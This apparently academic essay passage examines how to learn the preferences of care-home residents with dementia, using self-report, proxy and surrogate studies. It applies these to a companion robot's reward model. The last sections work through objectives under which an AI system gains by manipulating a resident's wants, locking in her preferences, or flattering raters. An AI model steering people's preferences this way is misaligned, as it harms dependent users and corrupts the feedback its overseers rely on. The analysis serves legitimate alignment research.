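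People can also regain the ability to answer. *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care* (Block and Roberts, 2025) used the records of 357,321 residents of American nursing homes who had two assessments of their preferences in 2019. For 40,799 of them, a different person answered the second time. About a third of these changes (nearly 14,000) were from a relative or staff member back to the resident, and residents' cognition had improved in every such group. Dementia was almost as common among residents who took over from their families (46.5%) as among those whose families took over from them (50%). If a care home switches Ruth's robot to staff ratings during a chest infection, somebody needs to switch it back to hers when she can answer again.

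### Better questions and picture aids

Some inconsistency comes from the questionnaire. For *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures* (2020), Engel, Bucholc and colleagues went through six standard questionnaires with nine people with mild dementia and 17 carers. The participants found some questions ambiguous, abstract or upsetting, and some questions combined two topics. A woman who enjoys her meals but not the company can truthfully answer either yes or no to "Do you enjoy your meals and the company?", and she may well give a different answer next week. Splitting that question in two would make her look more reliable, even though she hadn't changed.

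Talking Mats is a set of picture symbols that a person sorts on a mat according to how she feels about each one, so she has less need to find words and remember the options. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings*, a systematic review, reports good outcomes from such aids for people with cognitive impairment and their care partners, and sometimes for professionals. It also notes that the care partner or professional usually chooses the topic. If the assistant brings out the symbols for food, Ruth can clearly show that she dislikes fish, but she can't easily show that what she minds is eating alone.

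### Checking choices against what people do

Behaviour analysts, who study how people's surroundings and the results of their actions shape what they do, use another method, called a preference assessment, to find out what someone likes. They put real objects or activities in front of her and record what she chooses. The assessor can offer every possible pair, which takes 15 choices for six items, or set out all six at once. If all six are set out, she picks one and uses it for about 30 seconds, then the assessor takes it away and she chooses from the rest until nothing remains. This takes only five real choices, because the last item has no alternative, and the assessor averages the order over several sessions to get a ranking. An assessor can also offer one item at a time, or leave everything on a table for ten minutes and time how long she spends with each.

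The assessor then checks the ranking by leaving items with her and seeing whether she uses the ones she ranked highest. This is more informative than another interview because it compares her choices with what she does. The comparison can also show which format works best. In a study of six older women with cognitive disorders by Ford and colleagues, described in Behaviorist Book Club's *Preference Assessment in ABA*, offering one item at a time, especially in words, produced more consistent responses than ranking did and better predicted what the women later did. Most of the women's preferences, assessed this way, stayed stable for 20 to 32 weeks. In an earlier study by Raetz and colleagues, also summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, about half of the participants with dementia had the same favourites three to five months later.

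A month-old ranking may therefore still be useful, but a care home shouldn't assume it is. Staff also can't simply keep repeating the assessment. One of Raetz's participants protested, "Why are you asking me again? I thought I just did this."

### Four residents in New Zealand

Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, tested whether small changes in manner would alter the results. They worked with four residents of two care homes, aged 80 to 96, whom they call Anna, Luka, Nina and Dorothy. According to their carers, Luka had mild impairment and the others moderate. All four spoke in full sentences and consented for themselves. Each had four standard sessions, then two more standard sessions and four adapted ones in random order.

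Dorothy's results show most clearly how politeness can look like preference. Before the sessions, she and her carers told the researchers that she enjoyed drawing. In the standard sessions, she picked the drawing pad and pens third, fourth or fifth out of six items, but the researchers found the pad unused when they returned for the next session. Dorothy also praised the items, offered her visitors tea and asked how much they were selling things for. So the researchers began the adapted sessions by telling her that somebody had already paid for the items, that nothing was for sale and that she wouldn't offend anyone by disliking something. She then picked drawing in only one session, and picked it last. Her ranking of the other items hardly changed, with a puzzle, colouring and Scrabble among her favourites.

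If the researchers had repeated the standard assessment 25 times, they would probably have become very sure that Dorothy moderately liked drawing. Asking her carers wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because they agreed with her, but the unused pad revealed it.

Anna's results changed the most. She could use any of seven items for ten minutes, but in the standard sessions she mainly wanted to talk to the researchers, who answered only with remarks like "I see". She spent less than 5% of the time on cards and a magazine and never touched the book. Before the adapted sessions, a researcher chatted with her for ten minutes, then explained that she had some papers to fill in. In these sessions, Anna spent an average of 58% of the time with the book, ranging from 4% to 82%. Someone who had seen only the standard sessions might have mistaken her wish to talk first for a lack of interests.

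The results for the other two were less clear. Nina spent little time with anything in either form, and used the book less in the adapted sessions (5% of the time, compared with 14%). She often talked about being lonely, and once said that nobody there talked to her. The assessment only ranked objects, so it couldn't measure a preference for company. Staff suspected that Luka chose things to please people. When the researchers told him that he couldn't offend them and asked him to explain his choices, his ranking stayed much the same. Either his choices had been sincere from the start or the reassurance didn't work. The researchers thought he might be choosing the items he liked to talk about.

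This study of four people can show that manner sometimes changes the answer, but not how often. The adapted sessions also came later on average, so practice may have contributed. All four residents showed more signs of happiness in the adapted sessions, which is the most awkward result for a robot that learns from smiles. Anna's rate rose from between 0.2 and 0.3 a minute to between 0.4 and 0.5. She had a better book session, but she had also just had a pleasant chat. If Ruth's robot becomes chattier and plays the same songs, she may smile more, and software that credits the smiles to the songs will learn something false.

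### Fatigue and the burden of answering

The clearest measurement of how much feedback someone can give before it becomes too tiring comes from people without dementia. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao asked ten adults with paralysis, whose cognition was close to normal, how a kitchen robot should behave. Each participant watched videos of the robot and gave feedback in three ways on its speed, how near it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing.

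Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Participants took 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds to say or type what they thought in their own words. They found commenting less demanding mentally and physically than the questionnaire, even though it took longer. Commenting scored as slightly more frustrating than the questionnaire, but only because of one participant, who had to comment straight after the comparisons and was exhausted by them.

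This is good evidence that exhaustive comparison is a bad way to question people who tire easily. It doesn't show which method captured their preferences most accurately, because the researchers never compared the resulting robot behaviour. A language model turned the free comments into rules for the robot, and the participants mostly agreed afterwards that the rules suited them, but this doesn't establish that the rules were accurate, as with the care-planning agent ACPAgent. The approach also requires people to put their reactions into words. Ruth gives the robot more information by saying "too loud" than she would through a dozen comparisons, but Walter can't give it feedback this way.

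In a Dutch study, *Visual analogue scales*, Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2012) asked 151 people with an average MMSE score of 23, most of whom had mild dementia, to rate their health from 0 to 100 on a drawing of a thermometer. They did this three times, with the top of the scale defined first as the best health imaginable, then as the best imaginable at their own age, and finally as the best imaginable at 25. Their average ratings were 73, 74 and 60. They evidently noticed what the top of the scale meant, since they rated themselves lower when the comparison was with a 25-year-old, as healthy people do.

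But fewer of them gave a usable answer on each successive scale. All 151 completed the first, which was a condition of being in the analysis, while 137 completed the second and 125 the third, so a sixth of the patients had dropped out by the third question of a very short task. Their relatives rated the patients' health on the same three scales, and 148 of them gave a usable answer every time. Because everyone took the scales in the same order, the patients' dropout could reflect fatigue or the difficulty of the third question, which asks an old person to imagine being 25.

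When people stop answering, a problem of noise can become one of bias. If the frailest residents stop first, the average increasingly reflects the preferences of the others. One person's data can become biased in the same way. Suppose Ruth answers the robot's questions when she is cheerful and ignores them when she is low. The robot will then have a detailed record of what she likes on good days and almost nothing about the days when she most needs it to get things right. Asking more questions would mainly add data about her good days.

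### Agreeing, being grateful and being afraid to complain

Dependence makes bias more likely, because a resident has reasons to give the answer that keeps people friendly. The simplest form of this bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever one's actual view. Consistency studies can't detect it and may even count it as reliability, since a resident who calls everything on the PELI important at both interviews gets a perfect consistency score.

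Researchers can detect acquiescence by asking a question both ways round. Suppose 40% of a home's residents say yes to any question, the rest answer truthfully, and half of each group likes the robot. When asked "Do you like the robot?", 70% will say yes (the 40%, plus half of the remaining 60%). When asked "Would you rather be without it?", 70% will also say yes. If everyone answered truthfully, the two figures would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 140%, and the extra 40 points are the share of residents who say yes to everything.

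Gratitude is harder to detect. If that 40% are eager to be nice about the robot, they will say yes to the first question and no to the second. The share of yes answers will then be 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%, so nothing will look wrong even though only half the residents like the robot. Fear of complaining and honest liking produce the same pattern, so researchers can't distinguish the three using interviews alone.

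In Bigwood and colleagues' study, the residents who answered the questionnaires disagreed that the assessment was too long or too difficult, and Nina disagreed that she liked the setting. This counts against the idea that they simply agreed with every statement. Yet Nina also strongly agreed that she had enjoyed the standard assessment, even though observers recorded her frowning, grimacing or showing other signs of unhappiness up to once a minute during it. She may have been polite, or she may have enjoyed the visit while feeling sad about how rare visits were. The researchers left the room while the residents filled in the forms, which removed some of the pressure to answer positively, but the residents still knew who would collect the forms.

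Older people may also follow rules of courtesy that an assessor hasn't thought of. Bigwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which some participants held back from choosing to avoid seeming greedy, and others thought they were helping with a taste test. This courtesy is common at any age, but someone who has forgotten that she lives in a care home may think the assessor is her guest and should have the biscuits.

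Care routines can also leave people with few chances to express a preference. *The support of autonomy for nursing home residents with dementia* (Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,815 observations of morning care among 55 residents on eight Dutch wards. Staff often took over tasks whether or not residents could have made the choice themselves. If a care assistant picks out Ruth's blouse every morning and Ruth puts it on, her cooperation is very little evidence of which blouse she prefers. A system that treats her lack of protest as approval would learn the assistant's taste and attribute it to Ruth.

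None of these studies measured fear of complaining directly, which would be hard because the most frightened residents have the most reason to hide their fear from an interviewer. The reason to take it seriously is how much residents depend on the people asking, as Ruth does on her care assistant. Dorothy's researchers could truthfully tell her that the items weren't theirs and that nothing depended on her answer. Ruth's assistant can't say the same if the home has just bought the robot and the assistant's manager wants it to succeed.

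Someone with no stake in the answer could ask instead, and could offer Ruth two things the home is equally willing to provide, such as the robot or a record player, so that neither choice is a complaint. Staff can also look for the equivalent of Dorothy's drawing pad. They could leave the robot switched off within Ruth's reach, with one large button to start it, and note whether she presses the button when nobody is there to please. If she presses it most days, that is better evidence that she wants the robot than a month of five-star ratings. If she never does, she may not want it, or she may have forgotten what the button is for, so a carer would have to show her a few times before drawing a conclusion.

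## Do relatives and staff report the person's own preferences?

When Ruth can't tell the staff whether she wants the robot, they will probably ask her daughter or the care assistant. They could ask "How would Ruth rate the robot?", which calls for a prediction of Ruth's answer, or "How do you rate the robot for Ruth?", which calls for the proxy's own opinion. Her daughter could honestly answer the first with four stars and the second with one, because she can't bear the robot's songs but knows that her mother smiles at them. The robot's screen shows five stars and no question, so whoever fills it in has to decide which question to answer.

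Even the first question is about Ruth as she is now. Substituted judgment requires the answer she would have given if her capacity were intact, which may be different again.

### The gap between self-ratings and proxy ratings

Relatives and staff who act as proxies can be asked for their own opinion or asked to predict the person's answer. Researchers have compared these two questions mainly for quality of life, because many quality-of-life questionnaires have one version for the person with dementia and another for a proxy. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 96 studies in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*. Proxies usually rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did. The average gap was 0.53 standard deviations when proxies gave their own opinion and 0.25 when they predicted the person's answer.

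A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it lets researchers combine questionnaires with different scales. If self-ratings follow a bell curve, a rating 0.53 standard deviations below the average would rank about 30th from the bottom out of 100, and one 0.25 below would rank about 40th.

When proxies gave their own opinion, the gap was wider in more severe dementia: 0.39 in mild, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe dementia, though the last figure comes from only four comparisons. When proxies predicted the person's answer, they were slightly too optimistic in mild and moderate dementia and too pessimistic in severe dementia, but Engel and colleagues had only six comparisons across all three stages.

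The advantage of asking for a prediction is also less certain than it appears from the two averages, because studies that asked different questions often used different questionnaires. On the most common questionnaire, the QOL-AD, the gap was about four points whichever question proxies answered. Studies that asked the same proxies both questions are a fairer test. In one by Bosboom and colleagues, people with Alzheimer's disease rated their own quality of life at an average of 34.7 points on the QOL-AD. Their carers predicted 32.1 and gave 29.5 as their own opinion, so asking for a prediction halved the gap.

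Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, found a more mixed result among 63 residents of Australian care homes and their relatives. On a scale where 1 is full quality of life, the residents averaged 0.77. Their relatives averaged 0.67 when giving their own opinion and 0.64 when predicting the resident's answers, so the predictions were no closer on average. The predictions matched individual residents slightly better, with an agreement score of 0.56 compared with 0.51 for the relatives' own opinions, where 1 is perfect. Every relative gave their own opinion first, which may have influenced the prediction.

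An average gap doesn't show how well proxies know particular people. If relatives rated half the residents two points too high and the other half two points too low, the average gap would be zero even though they were wrong about every resident.

### Agreement about individual residents

To measure agreement about individuals, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people being rated:

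intraclass correlation = variation between people / (variation between people + variation between ratings of the same person)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement falls if one rater always scores lower than the other. For answers in categories, such as "no problems" or "severe problems", researchers often use kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

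Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, studied 726 residents of 50 English care homes, of whom 377 could rate themselves. On the EQ-5D-5L, a general health questionnaire, agreement (kappa) was 0.12 between residents and staff and 0.17 between residents and relatives. They differed most on self-care, with no problems reported in 76% of residents' ratings, 14% of staff ratings and 10% of relatives' ratings. The staff figure includes residents who did not rate themselves and were probably more impaired, which exaggerates the difference. But residents' overall scores were still much higher when the researchers compared ratings of the same people.

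The proxies are probably right about whether a resident needs help with washing. She may have forgotten that someone helps her, be embarrassed to admit it, or see no problem because the help is good. Griffiths and colleagues also suggest that staff may overstate residents' difficulties because staff tend to take over tasks to get them done quickly. Neither the resident's rating nor the proxy's shows whether she minds being washed or would rather wash in the evening.

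*Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to the same questionnaire item by item. The intraclass correlation for overall scores was 0.35 between people with dementia and their relatives, and 0.14 between residents and staff. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the table, kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it can be fairly high even when only half the answers match exactly.

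| Item | Relatives: same answer | Relatives: kappa | Staff: same answer | Staff: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 50% | 0.55 | 43% | 0.31 |
| Self-care | 51% | 0.42 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Usual activities | 36% | 0.26 | 59% | 0.15 |
| Pain or discomfort | 51% | 0.42 | 57% | 0.16 |
| Anxiety or depression | 43% | 0.30 | 57% | 0.20 |

Most of the relatives rated people living at home, while the staff all worked in care homes, so we can't conclude from these figures that relatives know people better than staff do. The staff ratings also come from the same trial that Griffiths and colleagues used, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result. Among relatives, the intraclass correlation fell from 0.36 in mild dementia to 0.18 in moderate and 0.10 in severe dementia. The evidence for proxies is therefore weakest at the stage where people who can no longer answer for themselves depend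 on them.

Hussain and colleagues recommend that care home staff rate residents' mobility, self-care and usual activities, and that residents rate their own pain and mood. They trust staff on the first three partly because staff ratings changed more in line with clinical measures of dementia. Some of those measures rely on carers' reports, which may explain part of the match. The division is still sensible for judging how impaired someone is, but it helps less with learning preferences, because a care assistant who can accurately report that Ruth walks with difficulty may not know whether she would like to go for a walk.

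### Predicting treatment choices

Research on surrogates bears more directly on preferences because it deals with choices. Researchers ask a patient whether she would want a particular treatment in an imagined medical situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

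These studies, like the tests of prediction software, couldn't check predictions for patients who were already incapacitated. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios also involved treatment to save or sustain life, so the 68% figure is almost no evidence of how well surrogates predict preferences about meals or music.

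In the review, surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about treatment. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found less discouraging results in 34 articles relevant to dementia. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies reported between 64% and 75%. In several studies, dementia was one of the illnesses people had to imagine, so those results are less informative about people who already have it.

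Some of these studies found that discussion helped. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs by Sulmasy and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail. That would raise accuracy from 66% to about 79%, although people who have such conversations may be closer to begin with. In a larger survey by Moorman and colleagues, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

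Surrogates can also mispredict a patient's choice because they picture the illness differently than the patient does. In a tiny study by Volandes and colleagues, all eight surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted the patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. The result might not hold up in a larger study, but it suggests that some errors have little to do with how well the surrogate knows the patient.

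People's confidence that they know their partner's wishes is a poor guide to whether they do. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people in Switzerland about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave exactly the answer their partner had given. While 7.5% were wrong about whether living without pain mattered to their partner, 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die did. People who thought they knew their partner's wishes very well averaged only about 0.7 more correct answers out of 11 than those who said they didn't.

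The evidence closest to daily care comes from a few studies of values in care in Clayton and colleagues' review. Whitlatch and colleagues studied 267 pairs and found that relatives generally knew which values were important to the person but underestimated how important most of them were. Miller and colleagues studied 228 pairs and found that relatives underestimated how much people cared about who helped them, not being a burden, and social activities. A companion robot affects all three, and a relative who makes the same mistakes may not notice if the robot handles these concerns badly.

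### High agreement and chance

A proxy can predict a person's choices correctly most of the time and still know very little about her. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who were in an American emergency department for reasons other than stroke. The patients imagined having a stroke and made four decisions about treatment or joining a trial, and the people accompanying them predicted their choices. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

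Kappa compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first decision was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates said their patient would. The pairs matched in 192 cases, or 96%. But if the surrogates' 195 yeses and five noes had been assigned to patients at random, about 95.1% of the pairs would have matched. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Five patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted it.

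The second decision was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 87% of the time but identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. Assuming that nobody wanted it would have been correct 90.5% of the time. Across the four decisions, predicting the most popular answer for every patient would have been correct 81% of the time, more often than the surrogates were, but someone would first have to find out which answer was most popular.

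Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here, because it can be very low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer another statistic, AC1, which was 0.96 for the first decision and 0.87 for the second. AC1 is reasonable if a doctor wants to know how often a surrogate will be right. But the main reason to ask Ruth's daughter, rather than look up what most women of 84 like, is that she may know how Ruth differs from them, and kappa is a better guide to that. The objection to kappa also doesn't apply to the fourth decision, about joining a trial with a complicated design, because the patients were fairly evenly split. The surrogates were right 49% of the time on that decision, though some patients may not have had a settled view to predict.

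The same problem affects the highest score in the Swiss study. 94.6% of people said they would refuse life-prolonging treatment if there were no hope of recovery, but only 81% correctly identified their partner's answer. About a tenth said they had no idea what their partner would want.

Low raw agreement can be misleading too, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When van Haitsma and colleagues interviewed nursing-home residents twice, the residents repeated only about two-thirds of their ratings exactly, and *Preference consistency* reports a figure of 56% for American veterans' homes. A proxy who matched a resident's ratings 60% of the time on the same questions would be doing about as well as anyone could expect.

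### Why proxies answer differently

Relatives often judge a person's life by comparing it with the past. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) compared over 1,000 pairs of ratings from staff and relatives in 86 English care homes. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.35, and 28% of relatives rated the resident's quality of life as poor, compared with 11% of staff. In interviews, relatives tended to talk about what the resident had lost. A niece who remembered what her uncle used to be like said that he had "no life at all". *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) reports that people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers instead. Ruth, a former music teacher, may think she is doing well for someone in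 her care home, while her daughter thinks about how she can no longer play.

The staff Robertson and colleagues interviewed often equated good care with a good life. One nurse found the questionnaire hard because she wanted to say that everyone had an amazing quality of life, and a low score made her wonder what she was doing wrong. Under the questionnaire's instructions, however, proxies should answer as the resident would. Some relatives tried to do this. One daughter chose "fair" because she thought her mother would have wanted to live with one of her children. But some staff were evidently rating their own work, so even with the right question printed on Ruth's robot, the assistant might answer a different one.

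Proxies' own troubles also affect their ratings. Smith and colleagues note that carers find it hard to separate the person's quality of life from the effect of the person's illness on their own quality of life. One wife in the care-home interviews remembered her husband telling her, before they married, not to put him in a care home. She had since decided to do so, and that probably affected how she rated his life there. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, identify distress as a factor in paid carers' ratings.

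Surrogates also project their own wishes onto the person. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Projection is hard to detect because it gives the right answer when two people want the same thing. If Ruth and her daughter both love Schubert, the daughter can predict her mother's choice by assuming it matches her own, and she will be wrong only where their tastes differ.

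Some surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. It also cites a review which found that family members were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. So the wording of the question matters, even if some people ignore it.

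Finally, nobody sees the whole of Ruth's day. The care assistant sees her while washing and dressing her, when residents are often agitated, and the night staff may hardly see her awake. Her daughter visits on Sundays, when Ruth has company and may be livelier than usual. They could all accurately describe what they saw and still disagree about whether Ruth enjoys the robot.

### What a reward model learns from proxies

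A reward model fitted to proxy ratings learns to predict the proxy's ratings, including any systematic errors. An error that is the same for every option does no harm, because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two options' scores. If Ruth's daughter rates every song one unit too low, the error cancels out and the robot still ranks the songs correctly. The average gap that Engel and colleagues measured would also be harmless if it were the same for every option.

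An error that affects some options more than others doesn't cancel. Suppose Ruth now prefers a pop song to Schubert by one unit, but her daughter's dislike of pop takes two units off the pop song whenever she compares the two for her mother. The daughter's answers will favour Schubert by one unit. Collecting more answers from her won't help, because this is bias rather than noise.

The daughter is also likely to be more consistent than Ruth. With b at 0.5 for Ruth and 2 for her daughter, Ruth picks pop 62% of the time and her daughter picks it 12% of the time. If the robot pools equal numbers of their answers, pop wins only 37% of the comparisons. Software that estimated b separately for each of them could make this worse, since it would treat the daughter's steady answers as more reliable than her mother's. Someone who thinks Ruth's earlier preferences have authority might welcome the result,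 but the daughter's answers mix her mother's old taste with her own, and the robot can't separate the two tastes using the ratings alone.

Relatives and staff can agree and still be wrong about a person's preferences, for example if both assume that a woman who sits quietly is content. To detect this error, someone has to check their ratings against her own answers or behaviour while she can still express her preferences.

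Statistical correction can account for the typical difference between a proxy's score and the person's own. Smith and colleagues used questionnaires from 1,434 patients at English memory clinics and 1,030 carers to build a table that converts a proxy's score into an estimate of the patient's. But the table gives the same estimate for every patient whose proxy gives the same score. If Ruth's daughter gave two stars to both pop and silence, a similar table for the robot would convert both ratings to the same number, even if Ruth loved one and hated the other.

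None of these studies trained a reward model, and their figures can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be for Ruth's robot. Quality-of-life ratings don't measure preferences, since someone can be satisfied with her life and still want a different breakfast, and choices about resuscitation differ from daily choices. Relatives may predict which songs and meals a person wants better than whether she wants a ventilator, because they have watched her choose songs and meals for years. They may also predict them worse, if her tastes have changed since she became ill. Researchers could test this by asking residents and proxies separately about the same songs or meals and then watching what the residents chose.

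Until then, a robot should at least store who gave each rating and which question they answered. Respondents change often. In the American nursing-home records that Block and Roberts studied, relatives or staff took over from about 18,700 residents between two assessments of their preferences. If Ruth's assistant usually gives the robot four stars and her daughter usually gives it three, the ratings will drop by a star when the daughter takes over. Software that ignores the change of rater will register the drop as a decline in Ruth's enjoyment of the robot.

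## When illness or the system changes what a person wants

Even if Ruth rated every evening herself and never made a mistake, her robot could still serve her badly, because dementia or the robot itself may change what she wants while the robot is learning it. Developers usually ignore both possibilities and train a system on one fixed reward function.

### A model in which wants can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, 2024) drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. The process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. For a chess program, the reward for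 winning stays the same however the program plays.

Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has a family of reward functions, and the person's current one, labelled θ, can change from one step to the next. The system's actions can affect both the world and θ. Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state and include in it anything that affects how someone judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This suits dementia, because nobody can cleanly separate Ruth's taste for company from her tiredness or confusion. But it also means a change in θ may reflect a bad night rather than a new preference.

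Designers then have to decide which θ should be used to score each event. The real-time objective scores each event by what the person wants when it happens. Recommendation software trained to maximise clicks over time approximates this, since each click reflects what the user wants just then. The initial objective scores every event by what the person wanted at the start. Developers approximate it when they learn someone's reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over a long period.

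Let r(θ, a) be the score Ruth gives to evening a when her wants are θ. Over a week, the totals are:

real-time total = r(θ1, a1) + r(θ2, a2) + … + r(θ7, a7)

initial total = r(θ1, a1) + r(θ1, a2) + … + r(θ1, a7)

### Seven evenings

Suppose the robot can encourage Ruth to skip the communal dinner and spend the evening with it in her room. If it does nothing, staff take her to dinner, which she always rates 0. At first she rates an evening in her room −10. One evening of encouragement changes her taste, and she rates every later evening in her room +10.

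If the robot encourages her to stay in her room all week, the real-time objective gives −10 for the first evening and 60 for the other six, a total of 50. Going to dinner all seven evenings would total 0, so a robot with this objective keeps her in her room. The initial objective scores every evening by the preferences she started with, so a week in her room totals −70, and a robot with that objective lets her go to dinner.

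Now suppose the robot can't influence her, but her illness changes her taste from the fourth evening. A robot with the real-time objective would let her go to dinner for three evenings and offer her an evening in on the other four, for a total of 40. A robot with the initial objective would send her to dinner all week, because an evening in still counts as −10 by her old taste. By her new taste, she loses 40.

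The real-time objective does well in this case only because the robot can't influence her taste. If the robot could encourage her to change, it would score 50 by changing her taste on the first evening and only 40 by waiting for the illness, so it would speed up the change.

### How closely the objectives match the two selves

A robot following the real-time objective overrides what Ruth wants tonight for the sake of what it can get her to want next week. The objective resembles the view that her present preferences have authority, since it scores each evening by what she wants that evening, but nothing in Jaworska's defence of present values supports overriding tonight's preferences in this way.

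Adding up the scores also assumes that Ruth's −10 and her later +10 are on the same scale. Her choices can't establish this, because they show only how the options differ for her at the time. Carroll and colleagues construct a case that shows how badly adding up scores can go. In a version adapted to Ruth, a robot can work on her mood one evening so that she rates everything 20 points higher the next. She rates being left alone at 5 in her ordinary mood and 25 in the raised one, and being worked on at 0 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both moods, yet the robot gets its highest weekly total, 125, by working on her every evening but the last. Leaving her alone all week scores 35.

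A variant in the paper's appendix is closer to the present-self view. Each evening, the robot plans ahead but scores the whole plan by what Ruth wants that evening. It wouldn't encourage her to stay in while she disliked the idea, and it would offer evenings in once her illness had changed her taste. However, it would respond the same way if it had accidentally caused the change itself.

The initial objective fits the earlier-self view poorly because it starts from the day the robot arrived, when Ruth already had dementia. Dworkin also gives the earlier self authority only over critical interests, whereas the initial objective covers all her preferences, even those about supper and songs. Under substituted judgment, the competent Ruth could also have said, "If I come to like quiet evenings, let me have them." Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly represent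 wishes about how one's own wants should change.

### Reward lock-in

The initial objective can also reward a system for preventing someone's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, a robot helps a human player in a cooking game. The player likes delivering plates of food, and she comes to like any task more by doing it. A robot with the initial objective would stop her from picking up an onion, in case she came to enjoy that instead.

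Ruth's robot might similarly keep her from ever trying a quiet evening. Or suppose she was miserable in her first month at the home and wanted to see nobody. A robot that learned her preferences that month would have a reason to keep her away from the dining room just as she was settling in. Asking her again every few months might not fix this, because if the robot had kept her isolated, she might still say she wanted to be alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism of personalised assistants, which take a user's current preferences as their target and don't allow for later changes in the user or in society.

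### The same numbers with a different story

The numbers that make encouragement look sinister in the dinner example can also describe good care. Suppose instead that Ruth has become withdrawn. She rates dinner at −10 and staying in her room at 0, but after one evening of coaxing, she rates later dinners at +10. The totals for a week of coaxing are again 50 and −70, so the initial objective rules out what most people would call good care.

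Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two mathematically identical cases. In one, a system shows a man conspiracy theories he would have rejected, until he wants more of them. In the other, a system nudges a tired woman to exercise, until she is glad of the nudges. They conclude that the structure of the problem may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers can separate welcome from unwelcome shifts in preferences only by learning what people prefer their own preferences to be. Ruth may once have told her daughter not to let her turn into a hermit, which would be a reason to coax her to dinner and against coaxing her to skip it. But her daughter might misremember, and Ruth may have been thinking of a dining room where she could still follow the conversation.

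### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each to Ruth's week, assuming the robot can encourage her in both cases.

| Objective | What scores the evenings | Only the robot can change her taste | Illness also changes it from evening four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her wants on each evening | Encourages her from the start | Encourages her from the start |
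| Final | Her wants at the end of the week | Encourages her from the start | Keeps her in from the start |
| Initial | Her wants at the start of the week | Dinner all week | Dinner all week |
| Natural shifts | The wants she would have had without the robot | Dinner all week | Three dinners, then evenings in |
| Constrained real-time | Her wants on each evening, but the robot must not alter how they develop | Dinner all week | Three dinners, then evenings in |
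| Myopic | Her wants tonight, ignoring later evenings | Dinner all week | Three dinners, then evenings in |
| Privileged | One set of wants that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants she could have; none may rate the plan below doing nothing | Dinner all week | Dinner all week |

The final objective is the most permissive. It would score a week of encouragement at 70, because by the end Ruth would approve of all seven evenings, including the one she hated. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

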